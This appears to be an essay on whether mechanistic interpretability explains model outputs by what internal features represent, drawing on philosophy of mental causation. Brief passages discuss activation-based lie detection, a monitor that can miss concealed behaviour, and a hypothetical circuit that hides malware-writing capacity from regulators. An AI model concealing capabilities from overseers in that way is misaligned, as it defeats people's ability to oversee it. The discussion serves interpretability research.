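# Whether mechanistic interpretability explains what a model does by what its internal states represent

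## What is being asked: active features and what they represent

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is needed because engineers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Researchers usually report their findings in terms of meaning, saying for example that a state "represents Texas" or that a group of components "plans the rhyme". The experiments behind these reports may show only that a certain state was active and had effects, with the researcher supplying the meaning, even though the reports sound like explanations of what the model did.

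### Activations, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then adds to the values in that list. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention components bring in information from other positions in the text, and blocks called multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at each position. The network's activations at a given point are the numbers it computes there for a particular input. Anyone with access to the model can print them out, but they will see thousands of numbers with no evident meaning.

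Early researchers often tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single number in the list. This works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for images of cats and also for images of cars. One proposed cause is superposition. A network that has to encode more concepts than it has neurons may give each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons, and let the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues regard superposition as a hypothesis, not an established fact about large language models, because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

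A feature is a neuron, a direction or some other learned component of the activations that researchers treat as representing one thing. Definitions vary in the literature. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour concerning it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use it for any subspace of the representation and leave open whether the subspace means anything. The looser definition is safer to start from, because the stricter one requires a good deal of evidence before researchers can call something a feature.

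The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write out its parts. Let $x$ be a list of activations. The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are zero or positive, and the decoder uses $z$ to build an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

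$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so as to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. It grows when the rewriting loses information. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the entries of $z$ multiplied by $\lambda$, so every active component increases the total. The solution that minimizes the two terms together rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components out of many thousands. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate feature, a direction in the space of activations, and the matching entry of $z$ is how strongly that feature is active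 on a given token.

Neither term of the objective refers to Texas, poison, or anything else in the world. The objective rewards rewriting the model's internal state with few active components. The label comes later, usually from someone who reads texts on which the component is active. The rewriting is also not unique. In a larger autoencoder, one feature may split into several finer ones, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the field has no principled basis for preferring one division to another. They doubt that it needs one, since different divisions may serve different purposes.

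A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out part of a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder and a method for tracing influence between features, they drew a graph in which "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, and these, together with features for capitals, promote the word "Austin". They describe their feature labels as very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail.

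### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows this with sentences from two influential interpretability papers. In some of the sentences, features are things inside the network, connected by weights. In others, they are things in the input image that a neuron responds to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the "vehicle", and the object, property or situation it represents the "content". Williams and colleagues recommend these terms to interpretability researchers. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle, and the roads and rivers are the content.

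A researcher who calls a direction "the Texas feature" therefore makes two claims. The first is about the vehicle: this direction, rather than a single neuron or a pattern spread over several layers, is the unit that represents something. The second is about the content: the unit represents Texas, rather than the word "Texas", the American south-west, or whichever place has Austin as its capital. Either claim can be true when the other is false. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only structure that represents refusal, or may be only part of that structure. The claim about content would then be right, but the account of the vehicle would be incomplete.

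Representing something also takes more than correlating with it. Smoke carries information about fire because the two reliably occur together, but *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that carrying information in this sense is not enough for representation. One sign of the difference is that a representation can be wrong, as when a map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, while smoke without fire is not an error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out and criticises Harding's (2023) criteria for representation, which require not only that a state carry information but also that the system use the information to perform its task and that the state be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues list the candidates as the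 state's relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples and to other states.

### Four claims about one answer

An invented example helps to separate claims that reports on real models often run together. Suppose that a user describes a mushroom to a language model and asks whether it is good for supper. The model answers: "do not eat it". A researcher passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder and finds that component 4,117, which carries the label "poisonous", was strongly active on the description. The researcher might now claim any of the following:

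1. The "poisonous" feature was active while the model processed the question.
2. The feature tracks poisonousness.
3. Changing the feature changes the answer.
4. The model answered as it did because the feature represented the mushroom as poisonous.

A recording is enough for claim 1, but what the researcher has recorded depends on the instrument. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts this dependence on measurement before all its other principles. It applies fairly strongly to a component that exists only relative to one trained autoencoder.

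For claim 2 the researcher needs many inputs, including awkward ones. If the label is right, the feature should be active on death caps, foxglove and antifreeze, and inactive on chanterelles and on figurative uses such as "a poisonous atmosphere at the office". A good result would show that the activations contain information about poison, but not that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model refuses, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Neuroscientists have met the same problem in the human brain. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that the category of a seen object is decodable across much of the visual system, although only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see.

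Testing claim 3 requires an intervention, a change to an internal state while the model runs. The researcher sets component 4,117 to zero, asks about the same mushroom again and checks whether the warning disappears. The researcher then strengthens the component while the model reads about a supermarket button mushroom and checks whether a warning appears. Changes to randomly chosen components serve as a control. Experiments by Nourbakhsh and colleagues on two small Gemma models from Google show that whether a feature tracks something is a separate question from whether it affects the output. They selected features that predicted wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, removed those that merely followed the format of the question, and altered the rest. This shifted the balance between the right answer and its strongest rival more than altering random features did. However, it rarely changed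 the answer, and the direction of the effect was unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. A null result must also be interpreted carefully, because later parts of a network can partly compensate for a component that has been switched off.

Even if the mushroom experiment succeeds on all these counts, several accounts of component 4,117 still fit the results. It might represent poison or, more broadly, that the user is about to do something unwise. Or it might be a switch that makes the model produce prohibitions, which training happened to connect to descriptions of poisonous things. On each account, the component would be active on the death cap, and setting it to zero would remove the warning. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the experiment would establish the component's causal relevance but not its causal role.

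Claim 4 needs evidence from cases where these accounts predict different results. The researcher could strengthen the component and ask, "Is this mushroom poisonous?" The model should become more likely to answer "yes" if the component represents poison, but there is no reason to expect that if it is a switch for prohibitions. If it represents poison, the model should also be more likely, not less, to suggest this mushroom to a novelist who wants one for a murder plot. And if the component becomes active by mistake on a harmless species, the model should make the particular errors that a false belief about poison would produce.

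Results of that kind would narrow down the content. A sceptic could accept them all and still object that the component's causal connections explain every answer, and that "poisonous" is just a convenient name for the pattern. So claim 4 requires both the right content and a reason to think that having this content is part of why the output occurred. From here on, "explanatory gap" means the difference between claim 3 and claim 4. Philosophers of mind use the same phrase for the gap between physical facts and conscious experience, which is a different subject. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" for the disparity between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. That gap is wider and doesn't depend on describing models in terms of content.

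### Why explanation seems to need generalisation

A log of the mushroom case might record that on this prompt component 4,117 had the value 6.2 and that the words "do not eat it" followed. The log can be accurate and still give no basis for predicting anything about the next prompt. Most accounts of explanation require more than an accurate record. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that must predict new examples as well as survive tests by intervention.

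In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe a case in which an account of a model's internals met this demand. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness. Pointing out that the label had influenced the result would not have explained why CLIP went by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written text, which made it easy to predict how the model would treat other labels on other objects.

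Predictions about new cases need not mention content. "Whenever component 4,117 exceeds a certain value, a warning follows" covers any number of new prompts and mentions only the vehicle. A content-level generalisation states a regularity in terms of what states represent, for instance that a system that represents X as dangerous warns against X. It applies to mushrooms and frayed cables alike, and to a second model in which nothing corresponds to component 4,117. This breadth is useful because vehicles are not very stable. Hu and colleagues report that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features even when the larger subspaces containing them match, and that the algorithm a circuit implements can stay much the same across training and model size when the components implementing it change.

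*Representation in large language models* uses a map of Toronto to make a similar point about reach. If I have such a map, it should help explain how I get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how I get from any point in the city to any other. But a driver who uses only the highways arrives just as successfully as one with a fully accurate map, so representation by itself does not explain success. An explanation must also include what the system does with what it represents. For example, the regularity about danger holds for a model that is trying to keep its user safe, but the novelist's assistant represents the same content and recommends the death cap.

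### What depends on the answer

Much of the demand for mechanistic interpretability comes from situations that testing cannot cover. Barez and colleagues give the examples of detecting intentions that a model's outputs conceal and providing guarantees that hold beyond the inputs anyone has evaluated. Both require relying on a statement of the form "the model did this because it represented that".

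On the usual philosophical account, which Williams and colleagues summarise, a speaker lies by asserting something that the speaker does not believe. A lie detector that works from activations must therefore find an internal state that conflicts with the output, and must interpret that state correctly. It must also establish that the state is something like a belief. Belief is a propositional attitude, a stance towards something that could be the case, and a feature for the bare property "poisonous" falls well short of that. An engineer might attach an alarm to the mushroom model that goes off whenever the model recommends a species while component 4,117 is active. Ordinary tests may not have shown whether the component represents poison or is a switch for prohibitions, but the alarm's usefulness depends on which it is. If the component represents poison, the alarm will catch the model recommending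 a species that its own internal state marks as deadly. If the component is a switch for prohibitions, it will normally be off whenever the model recommends anything, so the alarm will stay silent in the cases it was installed to catch.

Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. The first detects a regulator's procedures and hides a capacity for writing malware. The second suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis when a user reports sharp chest pain and directs the user to emergency care. A method that detects only concealment might flag all three as the same deceptive mechanism. An engineer who wants to remove only the first needs an accurate description of what each circuit detects. With the wrong description, the engineer could delete the medical safeguard and leave the capacity for writing malware hidden.

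## Philosophical arguments on whether content can cause anything

Claim 4 is that the model answered as it did because the feature represented the mushroom as poisonous. Read in the ordinary way, this is a causal claim. There are several philosophical arguments that content cannot cause anything, and if any of them is sound, no experiment on a network could close the explanatory gap. Philosophers developed these arguments about human minds, where the conclusion is hard to accept because people are so sure that they act on what they believe, but nobody is that sure about a language model.

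One could instead give up the causal reading. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* argues that a reason can explain an action by making it understandable, without being its cause. It points out that Dutch has two words for "because", one that fits only "the thermostat turned the furnace on because the room cooled" and another that fits only "the duke stood up because the queen entered". The philosopher Fred Dretske, who compared those two cases, disagreed. He held that philosophers can reject at the outset any theory on which a thing's meaning has no causal relevance. Engineers have a practical reason to side with Dretske, since an alarm or an edit to a model has to act on whatever causes the output.

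### Computations respond only to form

The insensitivity argument has three premises:

1. A computation responds only to the form of its states.
2. The form of a state does not settle its content.
3. If a process does not respond to a property, that property makes no difference to the result.

It follows that content makes no difference to the output of a computation.

The best-known statement of the premise about form is in a 1980 paper by Jerry Fodor, reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*. Fodor's "formality condition" is that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. An operation is formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Fodor admitted that this leaves the notion intuitive, and compared it to operating on the shapes of symbols. One of his examples is a program by Terry Winograd that answered questions about toy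 blocks and carried out requests to rearrange them, though the blocks did not exist. Winograd had arranged the program's memory as it would have been if they did, so everything the program "believed" was false, but this had no effect on how it ran. Another example is a machine that answers baseball questions. If it prints that Robin Roberts won 28 games, the programmer may read this as a statement about the pitcher, but that interpretation does not affect the computation.

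Language models clearly satisfy the formality condition, because every step of their computation is arithmetic. Multiplying an activation of 6.2 by a weight gives the same product whether the 6.2 represents poison or represents nothing.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske describes a soprano who sings a plea on a very high note and shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the pitch and loudness of the sound break the glass, and nonsense syllables on the same note would have broken it too. Dretske contrasted this case with others in which meaning does matter. Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, holds that meaning never matters in this way in computation. He considers a machine that manipulates the symbols 0 and 1 to compute "or", with 1 standing for true. If its users decide that 0 stands for true, the same machine computes "and", although nothing in its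 operation has changed. He concludes that content is at most a convenient gloss that theorists add from outside.

Fodor did not draw that conclusion. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, and he courted her because he thought of her as Jocasta. To predict what he would do, one needs to know how he represented her. Fodor suggested that differences in content that matter to behaviour go with differences in form. "Jocasta" and "my mother" are formally distinct representations, so they can have different effects. The mushroom model could work the same way. Its activations differ depending on whether it represents a mushroom as poisonous or harmless, and the formality condition allows the two patterns to produce different answers. On this account, however, only form has effects, and content varies with it, though not always. Fodor imagined two lakes both named "Lake Erie". Two people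 might each think "Lake Erie is wet", with formally identical representations, but be thinking about different lakes.

Rescorla (2014), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, argues against the premise about form. He rejects the widespread view that digital computation is formal manipulation of syntax, and develops his alternative within an interventionist theory of causal relevance, on which causes are factors that would change the outcome if someone changed them. For example, the designer of an adding machine can state its rule in terms of numerals, which are shapes, or in terms of the numbers those shapes represent. If the rule about numbers describes the computation just as well, then there is a fact about what the machine would have printed had the input represented 8 instead of 7. Schweizer would reply that the machine follows the rule about numerals however anyone interprets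 them. The two sides agree about every output, so testing the machine will not settle their dispute, which is about what makes something one computation rather than another.

In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) concede that computation is insensitive to content but deny that this makes content irrelevant. They rely on computational indeterminacy, the fact that a single physical state can realise more than one formalism. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir gives the example of a single electronic gate whose output voltage is low only if both inputs are low.

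| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high as 1 (OR) | With low as 1 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Suppose the gate helps to control a robot arm. In one arrangement, high inputs represent pressure on the left and right sides of the gripping surface, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. The OR function then explains when the arm moves. In another arrangement, the same gate is used but low voltages represent pressure, and the AND function explains when the arm moves. According to Shagrir, what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If so, content can matter to the arm's movement by determining which computation explains it, even though no step inside the gate responds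 to content.

Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the outside facts separating the two arrangements are causal facts about voltages, not facts about what the voltages represent. She seems to be right about this gate, since an engineer with the wiring diagram from the sensors through the gate to the arm could predict every movement without knowing what the voltages represent. The example still shows that insensitivity does not by itself entail irrelevance, but a defender of content needs a further reason to think that content, not wiring, picks out the computation. Language models have a related indeterminacy about what counts as the vehicle, because researchers can group the same activations into neurons, directions or autoencoder components.

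### The physical state already suffices

When I raise my arm to switch on a computer, there is presumably a complete neurophysiological explanation of why the arm goes up. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses this case to introduce the worry that no work remains for my reasons to do. Jaegwon Kim made the worry into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Applied to content, it runs as follows:

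1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Having a certain content is not the same thing as having a certain physical property.
3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause distinct from it, unless the event is overdetermined, as when two bullets that would each have killed a man hit him at once.
4. Behaviour is not systematically overdetermined.

Content therefore does not cause behaviour. *Content and causation* lists the three options for someone who accepts that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause: psychological states have no physical effects, they are identical with physical states, or every action has two sufficient causes.

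Anyone can check the sufficiency in a network, because the weights and the activations at every position in one layer determine the probability of each possible next token by arithmetic alone. But the exclusion argument applies to much more than content. Component 4,117 is itself an abstraction from voltages in a chip, and those voltages are also sufficient for the output. If a sufficient cause at a lower level excludes everything above it, the activations have no effects either, and claim 3 fails along with claim 4. Kim denied that his argument generalises in this way, because he held that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. Still, anyone who accepts an intervention on activations as evidence about causes has some reason to look for a fault in the exclusion premise.

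Stephen Yablo (1992) explained the fault with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. The pigeon pecks when shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its being red was not a cause. The pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so "scarlet" includes detail that made no difference. "Coloured" includes too little, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect when it is just specific enough to account for the effect. Since being scarlet is one way of being red, neither rules out the other as a cause. He proposed that a mental state is related to its physical basis roughly as red is to scarlet.

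On the mushroom prompt, component 4,117 had the value 6.2. If 5.8 or 7 would have produced the same warning, then 6.2 is too specific to be the proportional cause. "The component exceeded 4" might be proportional, but it still describes only the vehicle. For "the model represented the mushroom as poisonous" to be proportional, the model would have to give the warning when a different vehicle carried the same content, and stop giving it when the content was removed. Proportionality therefore allows for causes described in terms of content, but experiments have to show that there are any.

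Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1990) conceded more to Kim. In one of their examples, a closed flask of water cracks as the water boils. The crack starts when a molecule hits the glass with enough momentum to break a bond. The temperature doesn't break the bond itself, but it ensures that some molecule will hit hard enough to do so. Jackson and Pettit called an explanation that cites the temperature a program explanation. Content could explain a model's warning in the same way if representing a mushroom as poisonous ensured that the model contained some state that produces the warning. Content would then be causally relevant without itself producing the warning, which is less than some of its defenders want.

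James Woodward's interventionism does without the idea that causes compete for the work. In *Making Things Happen* (2003) he defined causation relative to a set of variables $V$. A variable $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ relative to $V$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or the probability distribution of $Y$, while other interventions hold every remaining variable in $V$ at some fixed value. Let $Z$ be those remaining variables. Then there must be values $x$, $x'$ and $z$ such that

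$$P\big(Y \mid do(X{=}x),\, do(Z{=}z)\big) \neq P\big(Y \mid do(X{=}x'),\, do(Z{=}z)\big)$$

where $do$ marks a value that an intervention has set. Not every way of changing $X$ counts. For $I$ to be an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$, it must meet four conditions:

- $I$ causes $X$.
- At certain values of $I$, $X$ depends on $I$ alone and no longer on its usual causes.
- Any effect of $I$ on $Y$ goes through $X$.
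- $I$ is statistically independent of every cause of $Y$ that acts by a route that does not go through $X$.

Setting component 4,117 to zero comes close to this ideal, because the researcher overrides whatever the rest of the network would have computed for it. The criterion concerns what would change the output, so variables at several levels can meet it even though the voltages suffice for the output. In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, Rescorla (2018) argues that psychologists likewise explain behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered various factors, including psychological states. Let $R$ be 1 when the model represents the mushroom as poisonous and 0 when it represents it as harmless. If changing $R$ from 1 to 0 would remove the warning, $R$ is a cause of the warning.

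However, in a given trained model, the activations determine the value of $R$. If $V$ contains both $R$ and the activations, no intervention can change $R$ while the activations stay fixed, so $R$ fails the test. Michael Baumgartner raised this objection, and Woodward responded by amending the definition so that testing a higher-level variable does not require holding fixed the states it depends on. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a robust debate over whether interventionists can justifiably reject the exclusion premise.

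The amendment also requires $R$ to have a definite effect. It has one only if the different ways of making the model represent the mushroom as poisonous all affect the answer in the same way. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) give a medical example of a variable that fails this requirement. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one that promotes heart disease and one that protects against it. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind goes up. Causal abstraction is a formal way of stating such a requirement for a whole network.

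### Content depends on what lies outside

An intervention on $R$ changes what the model represents about one mushroom. It does not change what component 4,117 means, and the remaining argument concerns meaning in this sense. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, sets out three theses that are widely accepted and hard to combine:

1. Mental phenomena cause behaviour in virtue of their contents.
2. The intrinsic properties of the brain do not determine those contents.
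3. The brain causes behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

The premises of the argument from external content are the two theses about the brain, and its conclusion is that mental phenomena do not cause behaviour in virtue of their contents.

Hilary Putnam (1975) gave the standard argument that content depends on surroundings. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. An inhabitant may have the same internal states as a counterpart on Earth and say "water" on the same occasions, yet refer to XYZ. Stephen Stich (1983) supported the claim about causes with a principle of psychological autonomy. As Schweizer states it, all properties relevant to the psychological explanation of an agent supervene on the agent's current, internal physical properties, so two agents who are now physically identical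 inside don't differ in any way that matters to psychology. Stich imagined replacing a person with an exact physical replica, who would go on to behave in the same way. Neural networks are routinely replicated by copying their weights, and the copy assigns the same probabilities to every continuation of every prompt. *It Is What You Think* connects the principle with the rejection of action at a distance: if causes have to be local, facts about distant places or past training seem unable to affect an output now.

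Dretske's reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. When the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, a thermostat turns on the heater. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat turns on the heater because somebody earlier wired the two together, and Dretske called such an event a structuring cause. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

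He then applied this to content. Suppose that an animal's internal state $C$ indicates some condition $F$. For Dretske, this means that $F$ is certain to hold whenever $C$ occurs, given fixed background conditions. Suppose also that when $C$ leads to a movement $M$, the animal gets food. Learning strengthens the link from $C$ to $M$ because $C$ indicates $F$. From then on, $C$ has the function of indicating $F$, so it represents $F$ and misrepresents when it occurs without $F$. Dretske took the animal's behaviour to be the whole process of $C$ causing $M$, and the fact about content is supposed to explain why this process happens at all. Content can do this even though it depends on history, because structuring causes also lie in the past. His *Mental Causation* (1999) accepts that meaning is extrinsic and causation intrinsic, and denies that the reasons which explain behaviour also cause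 it. On this account, content has a role in causal explanation but does not trigger anything.

On Dretske's definition, $C$ represents $F$ only once learning has given $C$ control over $M$. Ludwig objects that $C$ already causes $M$ by then, so its representing $F$ comes too late to explain why it does. The link exists because $C$ used to indicate $F$, and indicating is not yet representing. Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, go further and argue that the real structuring causes are facts about which conditions occurred together, not facts about information. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that other critics wanted to know what content contributes on each occasion, whereas Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement. Ludwig adds that we would still explain a person's actions by their reasons even if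 we thought the person had come into existence five minutes ago, with no learning history.

The objection about order seems to me to refute the claim that a state's own content, as Dretske defines it, created the link. It does not refute the more modest claim that facts about a system's past relations to the world can explain why its states have the effects they have.

### Two networks with the same weights

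Suppose a publisher owns a large archive of mushroom guides, and a club of bond traders owns an archive of reports written in a private code, in which "mushroom" means a bond, "poisonous" means fraudulent and "eat" means buy. By coincidence, the two archives match character for character. Two laboratories each train a network on one of the archives, using the same design, starting values and data order, and end up with identical weights. Given the same description, both networks answer "do not eat it", and in both, component 4,117 has the value 6.2. Philosophers dispute whether training on text alone makes a network's states refer to anything. If it does, the component represents poison in the mushroom network and fraud in the bond network.

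Both networks satisfy the formality condition, and changing the content from poison to fraud does not alter any digit in either computation. Fodor's pairing of content with form works inside each network, where different activations correspond to poisonous and harmless mushrooms, or to fraudulent and honest bonds. It fails between the networks, where the same activations have different contents, as it did with the two Lake Eries. On an account like Rescorla's, which does not identify a computation by its syntax alone, the two networks could count as performing different computations, but this would not show that the difference affects the characters they print. Computational indeterminacy does not help much here, because Shagrir's gate was connected differently to its sensors and arm in the two arrangements, while these networks have the same connections to a keyboard and a screen.

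The activations suffice for the output in both cases, so the exclusion argument applies equally to both. The implications of Yablo's proportionality depend on the alternatives being compared. If the question is why the mushroom network warned against this species when it approves of chanterelles, "it represented the species as poisonous" has about the right amount of detail. If the question is why those particular characters appeared in both networks, "poisonous" is too specific, because "fraudulent" accompanied the same characters in the other network. Jackson and Pettit could give a program explanation for each network separately, with poison ensuring the warning in one and fraud in the other. Woodward's criterion also separates the two questions, since the mushroom network's answer changes if it represents the species as harmless instead of poisonous, but not if swapping one archive for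 the other changes what its words refer to.

The outputs do differ under some descriptions, since one network warned against eating something and the other against buying something. Fodor observed that no theory explains an act under every true description of it. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy, she is also insulting her future husband, but a theory of the mental causes of her behaviour could explain only the rudeness. Researchers who want to explain why one network gave advice about food are describing its output by its content. That content depends on the same history as the content of the component, so the two vary together. A sceptic will object that this only changes how people describe the characters on the screen, and I agree that it cannot show that content affects which characters appear.

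The autonomy principle implies that a psychologist of networks should treat the two alike. Dretske's distinction explains what this would leave out. The mushroom guides included warnings because people had died, and the traders wrote theirs because members had lost money. Those events shaped the archives, which shaped the weights. So the explanation of why a warning appeared just now is the same for both networks, but the explanation of why component 4,117 produces warnings at all is different.

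### Where training could serve as the structuring cause

The usual method of training, gradient descent, fits Dretske's story quite well. Take a simplified network in which component $i$, with activation $a_i$, feeds directly into the score for word $k$ through a weight $w_{ki}$. After each training example, the weight changes by

$$\Delta w_{ki} = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,a_i$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $y_k$ is 1 if word $k$ actually came next and 0 if it did not, and $p_k$ is the probability the network assigned to it. When the component is inactive, $a_i$ is zero and the weight does not change. If the component is active on descriptions of death caps, and warnings follow those descriptions more often than the network predicted, the weight from the component to the warning increases. Training therefore gives the component its effect because of what its activity coincides with.

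Dretske's account fits neural networks less well in other respects. His indicators are certain signs of what they indicate, while the components of a real network are only statistically related to anything. He also requires a state to indicate something before learning gives it control over behaviour, but gradient descent adjusts what a component responds to and what it does at the same time. A later stage of training could meet this requirement more clearly. For example, a model might learn from text to distinguish poisonous species but still supply recipes for them. Its developers then train it further on answers scored by human raters, who prefer warnings. Saved copies of the model could show that a component tracked poison before this stage and began to promote warnings only during it.

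Ludwig also doubts that simple reinforcement, which strengthens one link between a state and a movement, could prepare a state to affect behaviour as flexibly as beliefs do. Believing that you have insulted me might lead me to hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Similarly, the same component in the mushroom model may lead to a warning for a cook and a recommendation for a novelist. But on this point networks suit Dretske's account better than Ludwig's animals do, because gradient descent adjusts every weight between the component and the output, including those through which other components modify its effects.

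Ludwig also objects that reinforcement is sensitive only to stimuli at the system's surface, not to the distant conditions that a state is supposed to represent. This objection applies fully to language models. In the formula, $y_k$ records a word, and there is no term for poison. The product of the error and the activation reflects only that the component was active when the word appeared, which is essentially what Hofmann and Schulte mean by things occurring together. The two archives would produce the same series of updates.

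The guides contain those words because the mushrooms kill people, so poison is still part of the causal history, one step further back. But that history runs through writers who knew what their words meant, so some of the content that shaped the weights may belong to the writers' beliefs and not to anything in the network. *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content* (Bernache Maldonado, 2025) raises a related problem for theories on which a state's effects fix what it represents. If component 4,117 means "poisonous" because it produces warnings, that meaning cannot also explain why it produces them.

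Developers can repeat a network's learning history with a change, which nobody can do with an animal or a person. They could train the network from the same starting values on an archive in which warnings no longer follow descriptions of poisonous species. If no component that responded to the same inputs then promoted warnings, the correlation in the original archive would count as a structuring cause by Woodward's criterion. No rerun of this kind could distinguish poison from fraud, because changing what the words refer to would not change the text of the archive.

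Interventionism and proportionality establish, against the exclusion argument, that a model's representing one thing instead of another can be a cause of what it prints, but not that "poisonous" is the right word for what component 4,117 represents. In the mushroom guides, being poisonous, being unsafe to eat and being something that authors warn against nearly always go together, so training would have built much the same links for any of the three.

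## Philosophical arguments on what content adds to an explanation

Suppose that representing a mushroom as poisonous can help cause a model to warn about it. A researcher with the model's weights and enough patience could still calculate the probability of every answer to every prompt without using the word "poisonous". What would the researcher learn by adding that component 4,117 represents poison?

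### Regularities that only content picks out

In his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn answered with a story about an emergency call. A pedestrian sees a car swerve and hit a pole. He looks in at the driver, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the North American emergency number can predict that he will dial another 1. The prediction relies on what he saw, what he knows about accidents and telephones, and what he is trying to do.

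A physiologist could describe the same events as light reaching a retina, nerves firing and muscles moving a finger. That description might be complete for this man on this day, but it would not apply to a woman who heard the crash from her kitchen and dialled with her thumb, or to a boy who asked a neighbour to call. These cases have little in common physically, but they fall under one generalisation because each person learned of an accident and wanted to get help. Pylyshyn meant the point to cover machines as well. His 1980 article, also titled *Computation and cognition*, treats people and computers alike as physical systems whose behaviour follows rules that act on symbolic representations.

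Fodor had made a similar argument in 1974 about every science other than basic physics. Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges. People have made these with shells, banknotes and signatures on cheques, so a physical description of all of them would be an endless list of unrelated cases, and a statement that used this list in place of "monetary exchanges" would no longer be a law.

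The corresponding regularity for the mushroom model is that a system warns against whatever it represents as dangerous. If unrelated components produce the warnings about different dangers, the content description adds a generalisation that no list of components contains. But if a single direction is active in every case of danger, a rule about that direction covers the same cases within the model, and researchers need the content description only to compare models.

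Unlike the pedestrian, a language model receives only text, so a rule about strings of characters might explain its behavior as well as a rule about danger. Perhaps the model warns whenever a mushroom description contains "white gills", "sac at the base" or a name on a certain list. Researchers can compare the two rules by changing the wording. If the model still warns when a child describes a death cap without using any of those terms, the rule about strings needs another entry, but the rule about danger already covers the case.

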